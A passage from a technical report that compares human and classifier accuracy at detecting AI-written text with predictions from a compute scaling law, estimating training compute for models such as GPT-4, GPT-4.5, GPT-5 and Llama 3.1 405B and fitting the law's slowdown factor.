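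*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (October 2026) tested whether one reader could tell 60 published introductions to research articles from 60 written by Claude. The reader did not know how many were Claude's and judged 108 of the 120 (90%) correctly, mistaking six of Claude's for published ones and six published ones for Claude's. Claude wrote half of its introductions from detailed instructions about how such texts build their argument and half from a basic prompt. The reader recognised all 30 of the first group and 24 of the 30 in the second. More elaborate prompting therefore made Claude easier to detect, unlike the persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's games.

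Readers did much worse at detecting AI text in whole papers. In a 2026 study by Jain that Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons judged manuscripts of about 2,500 words (3,300 tokens) and were right only 54% of the time. For *Artificial intelligence as author* (2025), Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a complete emergency medicine paper about patient survival. Most reviewers did not recognise it as AI-written, according to a summary in ENTtoday, a publication for ear, nose and throat specialists. That result comes from one manuscript, so it cannot show how accurate the reviewers would be over many papers.

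The surgeons read more than three times as much text as Russell's experts and did far worse. Their expertise was in the subject of the papers, which is different from being able to recognise how chatbots write. A fair test of the estimate would use whole papers by current models and readers who have shown that they can recognise AI text. The 90% score on introductions suggests that such readers might do well, but it comes from one person.

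### Accuracy by reader and length

The table lists the main results. Token counts assume 0.75 words per token unless the researchers counted tokens themselves. The counts for Czech and Japanese are rough. Readers who saw texts in pairs had an easier task than those who saw one at a time.

| Judges | Texts shown | Tokens per text | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 lay readers | Self-descriptions | Short, no count | Early OpenAI models | 50–52% |
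| 1,634 lay readers | Poems | No count | GPT-3.5 | 47% |
| Czech readers without feedback | Pairs, many genres | 130 | GPT-4o | 55% |
| Czech readers with feedback | Pairs, many genres | 130 | GPT-4o | 65% |
| 390 Japanese lay readers | Public comments | 300–500 | Seven systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | Near 50% |
| 8 urologists | Abstracts | 330 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 56% |
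| 4 physicists | Research proposals | About 400 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 | 76% |
| 4 people who do not write with chatbots | Articles | 850 | GPT-4o | 52% |
| One expert who writes with chatbots (average of 5) | Articles | 950 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | 91% |
| Majority of those 5 experts | Articles | 950 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | Over 99% |
| 19 language-technology specialists | Mostly pairs, many genres | Varied | 11 models | 88% |
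| 1 informed reader | Introductions to papers | No count | Claude | 90% |
| 20 surgeons | Whole manuscripts | 3,300 | Not named | 54% |

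## Putting a training-compute figure on the tested models

Applying the scaling law to a tested model requires a figure for its training compute. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate this, but OpenAI has not for its recent models, so their figures are third-party estimates, mostly by Epoch AI.

The compute estimates do not need to be very precise, because predicted length grows only as compute to the power 0.154. A twofold error in compute changes the predicted length by about 11%, and a tenfold error changes it by about 42%.

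### Models with published details

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, explains that two produce the prediction and four calculate how to adjust the parameters. For Llama, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10^25.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two figures may not be independent, since Meta could have used the same rule. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a more detailed count of 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence, which it uses to test its hardware on this model. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, that is 9% more than the rule gives, because the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Using NVIDIA's count would raise Llama's total to 4.1 × 10^25 operations and lengthen the prediction by only about 1%.

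The rule also works for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that DeepMind later recommended. With the printed Hoffmann constants and S = 53, GPT-3's actual size and data give about 300 tokens, while the best split of the same compute would give about 350. So GPT-3 should do only as well as a balanced model trained with a third of its compute. For a model this unbalanced, it is better to use the parameter and token counts in the formula than total compute.

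### Estimates from hardware

When a developer does not publish a model's size, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Chips in large training runs usually run at 30% to 50% of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data.

Epoch AI used this method to estimate 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. According to the news site Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch's Josh You told the site that the newer H100 is about three times as good as the A100. The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so the A100's peak should be about 330 trillion. These inputs give between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (a new calculation). Epoch's estimate is near the bottom of that range.

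Epoch's guide nevertheless uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, a label for figures that could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. The arithmetic adds much less uncertainty than that, but its result depends on the leak being accurate.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch used these figures to estimate the run's cost, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and did not convert them into FLOP. This report's conversion gives a range from 9 × 10^25 FLOP with every input at its lowest to 7 × 10^26 with every input at its highest, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10^26.

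The cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on its training compute. In a later article, Epoch used $200 million as an illustrative cost, though a footnote suggests a figure somewhat below $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, $200 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

For several other models, Epoch AI had to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It collected scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, for models whose compute it knew. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. To estimate a model's compute, it read off the value that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median across benchmarks.

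This method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Epoch AI tested the method on models of known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The estimate for the largest Llama was 2.6 × 10^25, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times its true compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives some separate support for its estimate.

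A benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is the amount a model about as efficient as Llama 3 would need to match GPT-4o's scores. If OpenAI's methods were more efficient than Meta's, GPT-4o used less compute than the estimate suggests. Epoch declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the other models, so its training may have been more efficient. Epoch also left out reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute while answering.

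The benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the lowest hardware figure. The hardware figure deserves more weight because Epoch says it has better evidence about the cluster and the training duration than about the FLOP total. Also, the largest model in Epoch's accuracy check was Llama, so a benchmark figure for a larger model extrapolates beyond the tested range.

Among the older models, GPT-3.5's training compute is the hardest to estimate. The model came out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and if its compute was also between theirs, it was somewhere from 3 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but this is an interpolation and not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

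### Why GPT-5 is probably not the larger model

OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern.

The argument depends on the difference between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant and improves particular skills. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more from post-training by teaching models to reason through problems. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance, although the reduction varies by benchmark and the data are limited.

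OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model requires more experiments and more specialised data, and competitors were gaining ground. OpenAI probably chose a smaller model and scaled up the post-training as far as it could. Epoch's claim covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if all the experiments are included.

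Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. A working range of 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP assumes that training GPT-5 took between a tenth and all of the compute in the middle hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5's training compute relative to GPT-4.5's affects how to read the fifteen-minute games, in which Jones and Bergen replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. If GPT-5 had used more compute, its lower win rate would count against the scaling law unless the longer games explained it. If it used a tenth as much, the law predicts that people should need about 30% less text to recognise it than to recognise GPT-4.5. GPT-5 therefore cannot be used as the high-compute model in a comparison.

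### Credit for better training methods

The Hoffmann law describes how DeepMind trained models in early 2022. If a developer can now reach the same loss with half the compute, the law will underestimate the new model. The usual fix is to enter effective compute, which is the amount the older methods would have needed to reach that loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on two standard text collections halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with newer estimates and gives the halving time more exactly as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, compute efficiency improves about 2.7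 times a year, within the range of two to six times in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli reports a similar rate for running models instead of training them. Judging by the prices of models that anyone can download, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science benchmark fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Ho's measure suits the Direct Approach better because it tracks how well models predict text, and D is a difference in predictive performance.

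Llama 3.1 405B appeared in July 2024, 28 months after the Hoffmann paper. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, Meta's methods would be ten times as efficient as DeepMind's, and Llama's effective compute would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The ends of the interval for the halving time give 1.5 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. With S = 53, the predicted length rises from 720 tokens to about 1,030, with a range of 890 to 1,400 across that interval. These are new calculations.

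A tenfold credit is probably too generous. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models with and without particular innovations and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Ho's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, and from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. The Hoffmann law already includes both, so using a rate that also includes them would credit Llama twice.

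Tadepalli calculates that gains independent of scale totaled only 2.6-fold over those eleven years, or about 9% a year. That rate would raise Llama's effective compute to just 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP and its predicted length to about 745 tokens.

Meta's account of Llama also points to a modest credit. The model is a standard transformer with minor changes, and Meta attributes its better performance mainly to more compute and to better, more varied data. Cleaner data can improve benchmark scores without making a model's writing more like ordinary human writing. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports Meta's own scaling law, under which the best use of this budget is to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice DeepMind's ratio, so Meta's models and data do not follow the 2022 formula exactly.

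A benchmark-based compute estimate, like the one for GPT-4o, should not get the full credit for progress. It already measures compute in terms of models at least as efficient as Llama 3, so it needs adjusting only for progress between the Hoffmann scaling law and those models.

### Post-training compute

The Hoffmann formula gives a model's loss after pre-training and has no term for post-training. Adding post-training operations to the compute total would count them as more training to predict human text, but developers use them to change how the model behaves.

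For most of the tested models, the compute used after pre-training is too small to matter. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took an extra 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. Even an extra 30%, counted as pre-training, would increase the predicted length by only 4%. This later training can still change a model's style a lot, but no compute figure measures that change.

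For GPT-5, the split is unknown and could matter more. Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute spent on a larger model that the developer used to write its training data. A comparison with the scaling law should use pre-training compute alone where it is known, and treat GPT-5's total as an upper limit.

### Figures for each model

The ranges below do not count better methods as extra compute. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they apply Epoch's average error of 2.2 in each direction. The figure for Anita, the Italian model, assumes that it began as Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The range for o1 is the GPT-4o range plus 1% to 30%. *Inverse Turing Bench* has no separate row because it reuses transcripts from the five-minute games.

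Epoch's list dates from mid-2025, so it has no compute figures for ChatGPT 5.2, which the Finnish judges faced, or for the three models in the urologists' study. Results for these models can show how well people detect current models, but not whether detection rates vary with training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence and basis | Human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | High: size and data | Clark and colleagues |
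| Anita (Llama 3 8B) | 7 × 10^23 | Fairly high: size and data | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 | Very low: interpolation | *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*; *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*; Porter and Machery; Chein and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 | Medium: benchmarks | Wellyanto and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 1.9 to 3.6 × 10^25 | Medium: leaked hardware details | *Human or Not?* (with other models); *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*; *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*; Zhao and colleagues |
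| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 to 5 × 10^25 | Medium: benchmarks | *A Rigorous Turing Test* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 to 4 × 10^25 | Medium: benchmarks and cost | Russell and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10^25 | Medium: benchmarks | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes; Milička, Russell, Wang, Zaitsu and their colleagues; *Can Humans Tell?* |
| o1 | 1 to 6.5 × 10^25 | Low: assumed to build on GPT-4o | Russell and colleagues (o1-pro); Zaitsu and colleagues |
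| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 to 4.1 × 10^25 | High: size and data | Jones and Bergen, 5 and 15 minutes; Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 5 × 10^25 | Low: comparison with related models | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Low: assumed relative to GPT-4.5 | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes; Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 | Medium to low: cluster and duration | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes |

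## Comparing the prediction with the results

The scaling law gives the evidence per token, D, for a model of known training compute. With a value for the slowdown factor S, it also predicts how often judges will be right after reading a given amount of text. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests and the reading studies measured how often judges actually were right.

The comparison below uses the printed Hoffmann constants and the published size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B. For the other main models, it uses central compute figures of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 2.6 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and 10^26 for GPT-5. Apart from the published game counts and accuracies, all the figures are new calculations.

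### Tokens per game

A witness in a five-minute game probably wrote 30 to 40 tokens, judging by message lengths in other chat studies. *Inverse Turing Bench* includes a sample pair of transcripts in which one witness wrote 33 words in five messages and the other wrote 44 words in seven, an average of 6.4 words per message. At that rate, a witness would write about 35 tokens in the four messages of a median five-minute game, which fits the estimate, and about 95 tokens in the eleven messages of a fifteen-minute game.

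One pair is very little evidence, but the models' instructions support the same conclusion. Jones and Bergen told the models to keep most messages under 30 characters, or about seven tokens. Their persona instructions also called for most replies to be shorter than five words.

The comparison therefore uses 35 and 95 tokens. If messages averaged ten words, the figures would be 55 and 150. A machine could send at most about 190 tokens in a median five-minute game and 670 in fifteen minutes.

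### Compute needed to last a chat

Setting a model's k-performance equal to the length of the witness's text gives the training compute at which the model should go undetected over a text of that length. The table gives this compute in FLOP for S = 53, the median of Epoch's poll, and for S = 10, close to the poll's 15th percentile.

| Game | Tokens per witness | S = 10 | S = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
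| 5 minutes, likely length | 35 | 5 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^16 |
| 5 minutes, ten-word messages | 55 | 9 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 5 minutes, ceiling | 190 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 15 minutes, likely length | 95 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^19 |
| 15 minutes, ten-word messages | 150 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^21 |
| 15 minutes, ceiling | 670 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^25 |

Llama was trained with the least compute of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's tests, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 400 million times the training compute that a five-minute game should require at S = 53. A model with about 30 million parameters should be enough for such a game, or about 100 million if messages averaged ten words. Llama should go undetected for fifteen minutes even if it typed continuously.

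At S = 53, the passes are therefore weak evidence for the prediction, because almost any language model should have passed a five-minute game. The prediction does not explain why GPT-4o lost 78% of its games with about as much compute as Llama. At S = 10, the fifteen-minute game is a stronger test, because Llama's compute is close to the requirement if messages averaged ten words.

Lasting a game in this sense is also much easier than passing a Turing test. When each witness writes exactly as many tokens as the model's k-performance, interrogators who compare two witnesses should pick the human about 91% of the time. The 30-million-parameter model would "last" five minutes and still lose nine games in ten, so a fair comparison has to predict the interrogators' accuracy.

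### Predicted and observed accuracy

The next table applies the accuracy formulas for one and two witnesses. "Observed" is the percentage of correct verdicts, with a 95% interval for the chat tests. The two-party rows come from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Interrogators in that study judged GPT-3.5 human 50% of the time. The two-party rows show the accuracy expected with equal numbers of people and machines, and assume that witnesses wrote 35 tokens, as in the later five-minute games.

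| Machine and test | Tokens | Predicted, S = 10 | Predicted, S = 53 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with persona, two-party | 35 | 72% | 60% | 59% (52–65) |
| GPT-4 with persona, two-party | 35 | 69% | 58% | 57% (50–63) |
| Llama without persona, three-party | 35 | 75% | 61% | 62% (53–70) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, three-party | 35 | 72% | 60% | 65% (56–72) |
| GPT-4o without persona, three-party | 35 | 75% | 61% | 78% (70–85) |
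| Llama with persona, three-party | 35 | 75% | 61% | 44% (38–50) |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, three-party | 35 | 72% | 60% | 27% (22–33) |
| Llama with persona, three-party | 95 | 87% | 68% | 44% (37–52) |
| GPT-5 with persona, three-party | 95 | 85% | 67% | 41% (33–49) |
| GPT-4o, pairs of texts, Czech readers without feedback | 130 | 90% | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, pairs of texts, Czech readers with feedback | 130 | 90% | 71% | 65% |
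| GPT-4o, articles, readers who do not write with chatbots | 850 | 99% | 84% | 52% |
| Three models, articles, one expert (average of five) | 950 | 99% | 86% | 91% |

In the first four rows, the prediction at S = 53 is within five points of the result. That is surprisingly close given that S came from an internal poll, but these games are a very weak test of the prediction. For a three-party game of 35 tokens, the formula gives 61% accuracy against a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 66% against one trained with a hundredth as much. An experiment would need roughly 1,700 games against each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment had 1,023 games in all.

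The 2024 test found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although its designers had expected one. The scaling law predicts a gap of only one or two points, so this result is not evidence against the law.

The prediction fails most clearly for GPT-4o among the models that played without a persona. GPT-4o had the same kind of prompt as Llama and about the same training compute, so interrogators should have caught both equally often. They were right 78% of the time against GPT-4o and 62% against Llama. That difference is too large to put down to chance, so something other than training compute made GPT-4o easier to recognise.

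No value of S fits the persona results. A judge who only misses evidence should do no worse than guessing, but judges' accuracy was below 50% in all four three-party rows with a persona, and clearly below 50% for GPT-4.5. For Llama, the persona prompt lowered accuracy from 62% to 44% with no change in training compute. According to the formula, making Llama a hundred times smaller would have changed accuracy by only about five points.

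The mismatch is larger in the fifteen-minute games. Accuracy against Llama should have risen by about seven points with the extra text. It stayed at 44% overall, although the five-minute figure includes students, who were better at the task. Among Prolific workers, accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, which is still below chance.

The interrogators in Temtsin and colleagues' test identified GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of their games. The prediction at S = 53 is only 69%, assuming the witnesses wrote about as much as Jones and Bergen's did in fifteen minutes.

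In the reading studies, accuracy depended more on who the reader was than on anything in the scaling law. People who do not write with chatbots were right 52% of the time about articles for which the formula predicts 84%, while experts did slightly better than predicted on similar articles.

### What the results imply about S

The calculation can also estimate S from a measured accuracy, though the simplest version gives only lower bounds. Interrogators in the three-party games were right less than 91% of the time against Llama, so its k-performance must be longer than the games. With Llama's D of 0.129 nats, S must be at least 3 for the five-minute games and 7 for the fifteen-minute ones. With ten-word messages, the bounds are 4 and 11.

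The experts in Russell and colleagues' study were right 91% of the time after reading a single article of about 950 tokens. A reader given text exactly as long as the k-performance would be right only 83% of the time, so the k-performance must be shorter than 950 tokens and S must be below about 70.

These bounds don't form a range of 7 to 70, because the lower one applies to untrained people making small talk and the upper one to selected experts reading articles. Experts need less text than lay people, so their S could in principle be below 7.

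The accuracy formulas give an estimate of S and bounds on it for each group. The last column of the table shows the training compute a model would need, at each value of S, to go undetected for 5,600 tokens, the length of a typical scientific paper. Epoch's median S of 53 implies 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

| Judges | Machine | Implied S | FLOP for a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interrogators | GPT-4o without persona | 7 (4–15) | 9 × 10^36 |
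| Chat interrogators | GPT-4.5 without persona | 24 (10–130) | 4 × 10^33 |
| Chat interrogators | Llama without persona | 50 (17–800) | 3 × 10^31 |
| Czech readers without feedback | GPT-4o | 890 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Czech readers with feedback, whole session | GPT-4o | 110 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Czech readers with feedback, last pair | GPT-4o | 36 | 3 × 10^32 |
| One expert (average of five) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | 33 | 4 × 10^32 |
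| Majority of those five experts | The same | 8 | 4 × 10^36 |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty due to the number of games. If chat messages averaged ten words, the three values for interrogators would be about 1.6 times as high. The intervals for GPT-4o and Llama do not overlap, even though the same pool of interrogators judged both in the same experiment. If D depends only on compute, a single value of S cannot describe those interrogators.

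Feedback on 17 pairs of texts lowered the Czech readers' implied S from several hundred to about 36, close to the experts' value. The figure of 36 is rough because it comes from a learning curve, fitted to the results and read at the last pair. Using the S of readers without feedback would give an absurd forecast, that a model with less training compute than GPT-3 could write papers that pass as human. These readers miss nearly all the evidence, so their S does not measure the model's competence.

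The experts' S is the most relevant of these values because Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance with a trained expert as the judge. It ranges from about 22 for GPT-4o's articles, where a single expert was 95% accurate, to about 66 for the o1-pro articles altered to seem human. For a paper, these values give a compute estimate between 5 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^33 FLOP, provided that the scaling law gives the right D. This range, based on five readers, spans about three orders of magnitude, compared with nearly ten for the same length using Epoch's poll.

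A stronger judge raises the estimate again. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to use tools. A majority vote of five experts already lowers S to about 8, although accuracies so close to 100% give unstable estimates. *Inverse Turing Bench* also tested GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, on its 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. GPTZero picked the human in 89% of pairs when it read only the witnesses' messages, while the human interrogators were right in 55% of the same games.

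Most of GPTZero's mistakes involving ELIZA happened because it was designed to recognise language models. Without the ELIZA games, its accuracy was about 93%. If the witnesses wrote about 50 tokens each, as in the sample pair, that accuracy implies an S of about 3. Using an interrogator who simply pasted both conversations into GPTZero would therefore raise the compute estimate for a paper to between 10^39 and 10^40 FLOP. GPTZero also remained accurate when models were given the persona prompt, so the prompt fooled people without removing the evidence of AI writing from the text.

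### Barnett's reading of Chinchilla

When Barnett introduced the method in 2023, he suggested another way to choose S. It uses a graph from his paper with Besiroglu that plots k-performance against compute for slowdown factors of 2, 10, 50 and 250, and marks DeepMind's Chinchilla. He asked readers to consider how long a text Chinchilla could reason over coherently about 90% of the time. Someone who thought it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should choose an S of at least 10 but less than 50.

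The formula gives Chinchilla about 70 tokens (about 50 words) at S = 10 and about 360 tokens (about 270 words) at S = 50. Those lengths roughly match a tweet and a short blog post. For a 5,600-token paper, the formula implies 10^36 FLOP at S = 10 and 3 × 10^31 FLOP at S = 50. Barnett wrote that this kind of reasoning had persuaded him that training transformative AI would probably take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound.

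The experts' average of 33 falls inside Barnett's range, as do the results for two of the three models without a persona. But Barnett judged how well Chinchilla reasons, while the experts judged who wrote an article. Setting S from an impression of reasoning assumes that a model reasons coherently for about as long as it escapes detection, which is close to what the Direct Approach is supposed to establish. The agreement would be more persuasive if someone had measured both lengths for the same model. Barnett offered the tweet and the blog post only as an example, and a reader with a lower opinion of Chinchilla would have chosen a smaller S.

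### A shortcut for the paper estimate

Once researchers have measured how much text an expert needs to detect AI writing, they can estimate the compute for a longer text without knowing S. An accuracy of 91% after 950 tokens corresponds to a k-performance of about 465 tokens. A paper is twelve times as long, so D must fall to a twelfth of its value for the tested models. With the printed Hoffmann constants, this takes about ten million times GPT-4o's compute, or 4 × 10^32 FLOP.

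The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a steeper scaling law. With its exponent, the same step takes about a million times GPT-4o's compute, or 4 × 10^31 FLOP. The choice of constants therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about ten, compared with about a hundred when S is fixed at 53. Both versions assume that the loss floor is the true entropy of human text and extrapolate from articles by three models that differ little in compute.

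The target of 5,600 tokens may be too low. If a model's k-performance equals the length of a paper, a judge who reads one paper should be right 83% of the time, which most people would not call indistinguishable. Reducing that accuracy to 60% would require a k-performance about 14 times as long, or 77,000 tokens. At S = 53, this raises the compute requirement from 2 × 10^31 to about 5 × 10^38 FLOP.

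Epoch's range for the required length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, includes this stricter target. But switching between the two standards changes the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is more than varying S across the full range of expert values does.

### ELIZA and the 90% standard

Lay interrogators have not averaged 90% accuracy even against ELIZA, which used no training compute. In the 2024 two-party test, their accuracy would have been about 73% if they had faced equal numbers of people and machines. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, it was 77% after five minutes and 83% after fifteen.

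Prolific workers took part in both three-party experiments, so their results can be compared to see the effect of extra time. They correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 73% of the shorter games. If evidence builds up steadily, that figure should rise to 84% as the witness's text grows from 35 tokens to 95, and workers in the longer games reached 83%. Of the comparisons between different lengths, this one fits the formula most closely. But with only 73 shorter games and 95 longer ones, any result from about 68% to 93% would have been compatible with the formula.

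Taken at face value, these results mean that a lay interrogator needs about 175 tokens to recognise ELIZA with 90% confidence. At S = 53, the formula gives the same length for a language model with about 3 billion parameters and 3 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute. At S = 10, it gives that length for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would rank ELIZA above Llama. ELIZA matches keywords and fills in templates, so its replies should carry far more evidence per token than either model's.

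Interrogators also identified GPT-4o without a persona as an AI about as often as they did ELIZA. Some verdicts probably had little to do with the evidence in the text, since the two programs are unlikely to be equally humanlike. A few interrogators may not have been trying, and others thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI.

ELIZA's win rate in the five-minute games means that at most about 46% of the verdicts were random guesses. If the share was that high in all the games, interrogators who were not guessing recognised Llama without a persona 72% of the time, and their S was about 13. If nobody guessed, S was about 50.

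For the 5,600-token paper, those two values give estimates of 2 × 10^35 and 3 × 10^31 FLOP. An experiment could narrow this gap by paying interrogators for correct verdicts and giving each of them several games against ELIZA, then separately analysing the interrogators who nearly always identify it as a machine.

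## When the tested model is not the one the scaling law describes

The Hoffmann scaling law describes base models, which have had no post-training. Nearly all the models in the human studies were assistants that researchers steered with a prompt. The text that judges read may therefore have carried much more or much less evidence per token than the excess loss D suggests.

### One model, two prompts

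Jones and Bergen's persona prompt changed how a model wrote without changing its parameters or training compute, which makes it a natural experiment. It cut students' accuracy at telling Llama from a human from 74% to 55%. According to the accuracy formula, that drop requires the evidence per token to shrink by a factor of about 29. To get the same reduction from scale, Meta would have needed about three billion times as much compute. (This and the other conversions in this section are new calculations.) The compute figure is very rough because 55% is so close to guessing. But even if the students' true accuracy with the prompt was 64%, the top of the 95% interval, the prompt had the same effect as a 1,500-fold increase in compute.

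The models in the human studies differ in compute by a factor of about 2,000, and one prompt can matter as much as that whole range. Compute alone therefore can't predict how detectable an assistant will be. At most, it might indicate how hard a model would be to recognise with the most convincing prompt and post-training anyone could find.

Post-training may also explain why interrogators recognised GPT-4o as an AI much more often than Llama when neither had a persona. Researchers cannot check this directly because OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4o.

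### Base models and their assistants

Meta has released both versions of its Llama models, so the two can be compared directly. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style, then compared the models' text with the human author's own continuation on 66 features of grammar and style.

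The models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used the word "camaraderie" about 160 times as often. The base versions of Llama stayed much closer to human rates. A classifier that considered each feature separately was right about 75% of the time for the base models and well over 90% for the instruction-tuned ones. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did much better on the base models, so their text still contained plenty of evidence that a model had written it.

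*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well on one dimension of style where most other models failed.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to judge social media replies. The study took 20 replies each from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open models then wrote one-sentence replies in the style of each user. Eight of the models were small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B.

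When the prompt described the user's interests and way of writing, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The description made almost no difference to its accuracy. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. When the researchers also had each model write 20 candidate replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human, the main classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

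The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. Llama 70B was no harder to detect than the small models and was sometimes easier. If Meta trained the 8B and 70B models on about 15 trillion tokens each, the scaling law gives a D of 0.26 nats for the smaller and 0.17 for the larger. A classifier that was right 80% of the time about the larger model should then be right about 85% of the time about the smaller one. Other differences could easily hide a five-point gap, so this is only mild evidence against the law. The classifier's success in catching the base models is unsurprising, because an ideal judge would need only 7 to 11 tokens from either Llama model.

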